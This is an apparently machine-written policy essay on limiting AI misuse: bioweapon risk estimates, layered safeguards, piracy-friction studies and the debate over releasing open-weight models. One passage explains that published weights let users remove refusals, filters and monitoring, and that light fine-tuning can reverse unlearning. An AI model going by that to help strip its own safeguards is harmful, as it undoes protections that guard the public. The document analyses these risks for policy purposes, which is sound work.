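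The conclusion reverses if experts with murderous intentions are very rare. Suppose there are 900 novices and one expert, which gives a yearly risk of about 9%. If a new model raised each novice's chance from 0.01% to 0.1%, the risk would rise to about 60%, and keeping that model away from novices would prevent nearly all of the increase. The few known cases don't settle how rare such experts are. Aum Shinrikyo had the intent but lacked the skill, while Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, had both.

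A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries have to rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme. A state can train its own models and make its own DNA, so restricting model weights and screening DNA synthesis would do little to stop it.

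The usual way to lower every attacker's chance of success is to combine safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth. If one layer fails, another may still stop the attack. If three layers each let through 20% of attempts and fail independently, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2³). Publishing a model's weights breaks the assumption of independence, because users can then remove its refusals, output filters and account monitoring together. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed machine unlearning. An open model's safety therefore depends more on what its developer left out of the training data and on controls outside the model.

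### The argument that it is already too late

Kamachee and colleagues describe a common objection to safeguards, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It holds that once one company releases a capable model without safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse one will choose that model, so restraint by other companies achieves nothing. Several cases support the objection. People who wanted sexual images ignored Stable Diffusion 2 and kept using version 1, and people who wanted VibeVoice after Microsoft withdrew it could still download a copy.

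Safeguards on other models won't stop a person who can find an unsafeguarded one that serves their purpose well enough, but many people who might misuse a model don't fit that description. A teenager who would use an app on the first page of search results may not look for an archive of deleted models. New models can also do things that old ones can't, as the rise of abusive videos in 2025 showed, so each generation gives developers a new chance to limit misuse.

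Kamachee and colleagues list further benefits of safeguards that some users can evade. Fewer people come across explicit material by accident, abusive uses stay uncommon and seem less normal, and legislators can write laws against deliberately removing a safeguard. These effects are plausible, though researchers have not measured most of them for image models.

Researchers often justify publishing something risky by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think researchers should ignore this and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten developers each release a model because they expect the other nine to do so, all ten models are released, even if each developer would have preferred that none were.

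This is good advice for a field that might agree on a common rule, as the gene-splicing researchers did in 1974. It is less persuasive to a company whose competitors have already published an equivalent model, since the company would lose customers by holding back and have little effect on determined misusers. The advice also depends on developers broadly agreeing about which releases are dangerous, and in 2026 they plainly don't.

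For image abuse, the friction reply is stronger than the "too late" argument, because the harm is the sum of many incidents and many perpetrators are casual. For a catastrophic capability, the "too late" argument carries more weight once a sufficiently capable model is public, because the few people who would search hardest for it could do the most damage. The argument doesn't apply before then. Nobody has shown that any open model published so far could guide a novice through a biological attack, so a developer can't justify releasing a more capable model by pointing to the existing ones.

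### What the piracy studies found

Kamachee and colleagues cite an 11% to 14% rise in legal sales as evidence for friction. The figures come from a study of e-books, *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016). Publishers had hired companies to get links to pirated copies removed, title by title. Reimers compared the change in books' sales after they became protected with the change in other books' sales over the same period. She found that protection increased e-book sales by more than 14%, though another account of her study gives 11%.

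Most of the increase came from stopping casual infringement, and little from stopping professional piracy. This supports the claim that small obstacles change the behaviour of people who aren't very determined, but it is also a reason not to apply the figure to terrorists.

A later field experiment, *Internet piracy and book sales*, randomly assigned comparable books to be protected or left unprotected. Protection reduced the number of unauthorised copies online, but the sample was too small to determine its effect on sales.

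An experiment with a customised search engine gives clearer evidence on cause. In *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, Sivan, Smith and Telang varied how prominently pirate links appeared in the results. According to TorrentFreak's *Search engines can diminish online piracy, research finds* (2014), 80% of people who saw ordinary results bought a film legally. The share was 94% when the first page showed mostly legal links and 57% when it showed mostly pirate links. All the participants could still find both kinds of link, so the difference came from how easy the links were to see.

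Studies of website blocking suggest that it works better when it covers many piracy sites at once. Michael Smith, who worked on several of these studies, summarises the results in a 2023 memo for the Hudson Institute. When British internet providers blocked one large piracy site, its users moved to others and legal viewing did not increase. When they blocked 19 sites at once, legal viewing rose by 12%. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* reports that paid streaming clicks rose by 3.5% among the lightest users of the 19 sites and by 23.6% among the heaviest. Making access harder can therefore affect habitual users too, at least when they have a legal alternative.

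After one large deepfake site closed in May 2025, activity rose on other sites. This looks more like the first British case than the second. Authorities might achieve more by acting against many nudification services at once, or against the web hosts and payment companies those services share.

Legal sales measure piracy only indirectly, because a person who stops pirating may buy nothing. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how much a similar intervention would reduce image abuse. Even if such an intervention deterred 14% of the 1,000 would-be attackers in the first example, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would fall only from 63% to 58%.

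### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing dangerous knowledge can help defenders as well as attackers, and which side it helps more varies by field. Shevlane and Dafoe compare the two effects. An attacker gains little from a publication if they already knew its contents or could easily have worked them out, and nothing if they can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it alone.

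What a developer publishes affects who is in that zone. A scientific paper helps experts who hadn't thought of the idea, while code helps people who couldn't have written it. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. An open-weight release therefore extends the zone to people with far fewer resources, including attackers, honest students and small companies.

Defenders benefit if a good remedy exists and they can distribute it easily. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, since programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Knowledge of how to make a virus can be similarly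 hard to defend against, because some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which are even harder to replace than locks. People recognise their relatives and colleagues by voice, and they can't simply stop now that criminals can clone voices. Automatic detectors help only where someone can run them, and checking telephone calls could require surveillance of ordinary conversations. Attackers can also use a detector to discard the fakes it catches. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the benefits of publication for science and the economy, which could still outweigh that harm.

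Their framework suggests choosing between open release and managed access based on whether a developer can vet the people who need access to protect themselves or others. When millions of people need the knowledge to protect themselves, a developer can't vet them all, and open publication may be the only practical way to reach them. The people who design vaccines or track outbreaks mostly work for identifiable institutions, so managed access could give them a hazardous biological model without giving it to everyone.

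Computer hacking shares features with both fields. Like image abuse, it needs no special materials, but defenders can correct a flaw once they know about it. When Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this field low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. That assumption is now disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it (*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*). *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disputes the claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more. Anthropic competes with open models, so it has a commercial interest in the question.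 Even so, a correction protects only the computers on which it has been installed, and attackers with capable models can target the rest before their owners install it.

### The debate over open release

Open models are useful for research. Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists need a model's weights for several kinds of work on safety and on how models function. Researchers also need the same model to remain available so that others can repeat their experiments, and companies regularly retire closed models. Open models can also protect privacy, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

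Open models also limit the power of a few companies. Only the developer of a closed model decides what it may do, whereas anyone can adapt an open one to other languages, laws or values. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told *MIT Technology Review* that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models. She led the 2023 study *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues), which examined the risks of openness and considered other ways to achieve its aims.

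Releasing a model's weights doesn't secure all these benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research requires the training data, which most developers of open models withhold, and that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the makers of specialised chips. Managed access would still be a poor substitute in one respect, because a company that decides who may study its model can turn away its critics.

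The argument became a political dispute in July 2026, when reports suggested that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open models. A representative of nearly 200 start-ups said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies.

Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) replied that Anthropic's proposals still amounted to such a ban.

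Which open models could pass a safety test depends on what the developer has to prove. If the test covered only the published version, many open models could pass it and still become dangerous after fine-tuning. If the developer had to show that nobody could make the model dangerous, highly capable open models might never pass, and Iaso would be right about them. The stricter rule could still allow image generators, translation tools and most other open models.

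Advocates of tiered release accept that consequence. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively limit its risks, and to be more cautious as capabilities grow. They think waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Under their approach, a developer has to show that a release is safe enough, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to show how much risk a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out parts of the analysis needed to show the added risk.

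Asking about marginal risk works reasonably well for image models because analysts can observe the abuse, compare models and revise their estimates. For a rare catastrophe, there may be no incidents to count, so a lack of evidence could mean that a release is safe or just that nobody has yet succeeded in misusing it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover unknown kinds of risk or weigh the benefits of a release against its dangers. The tiered approach has the opposite weakness, because requiring proof of safety can block a useful model over a danger that doesn't exist.

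Tests before release also bind only developers that some government can regulate. The United States has tried to influence Chinese developers indirectly by restricting exports of advanced chips, the main physical input needed to train a large model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that such controls can work only at the right points in the supply chain. Restricting chips could reduce the number of companies able to train a leading model, but it would not recall a model already released.
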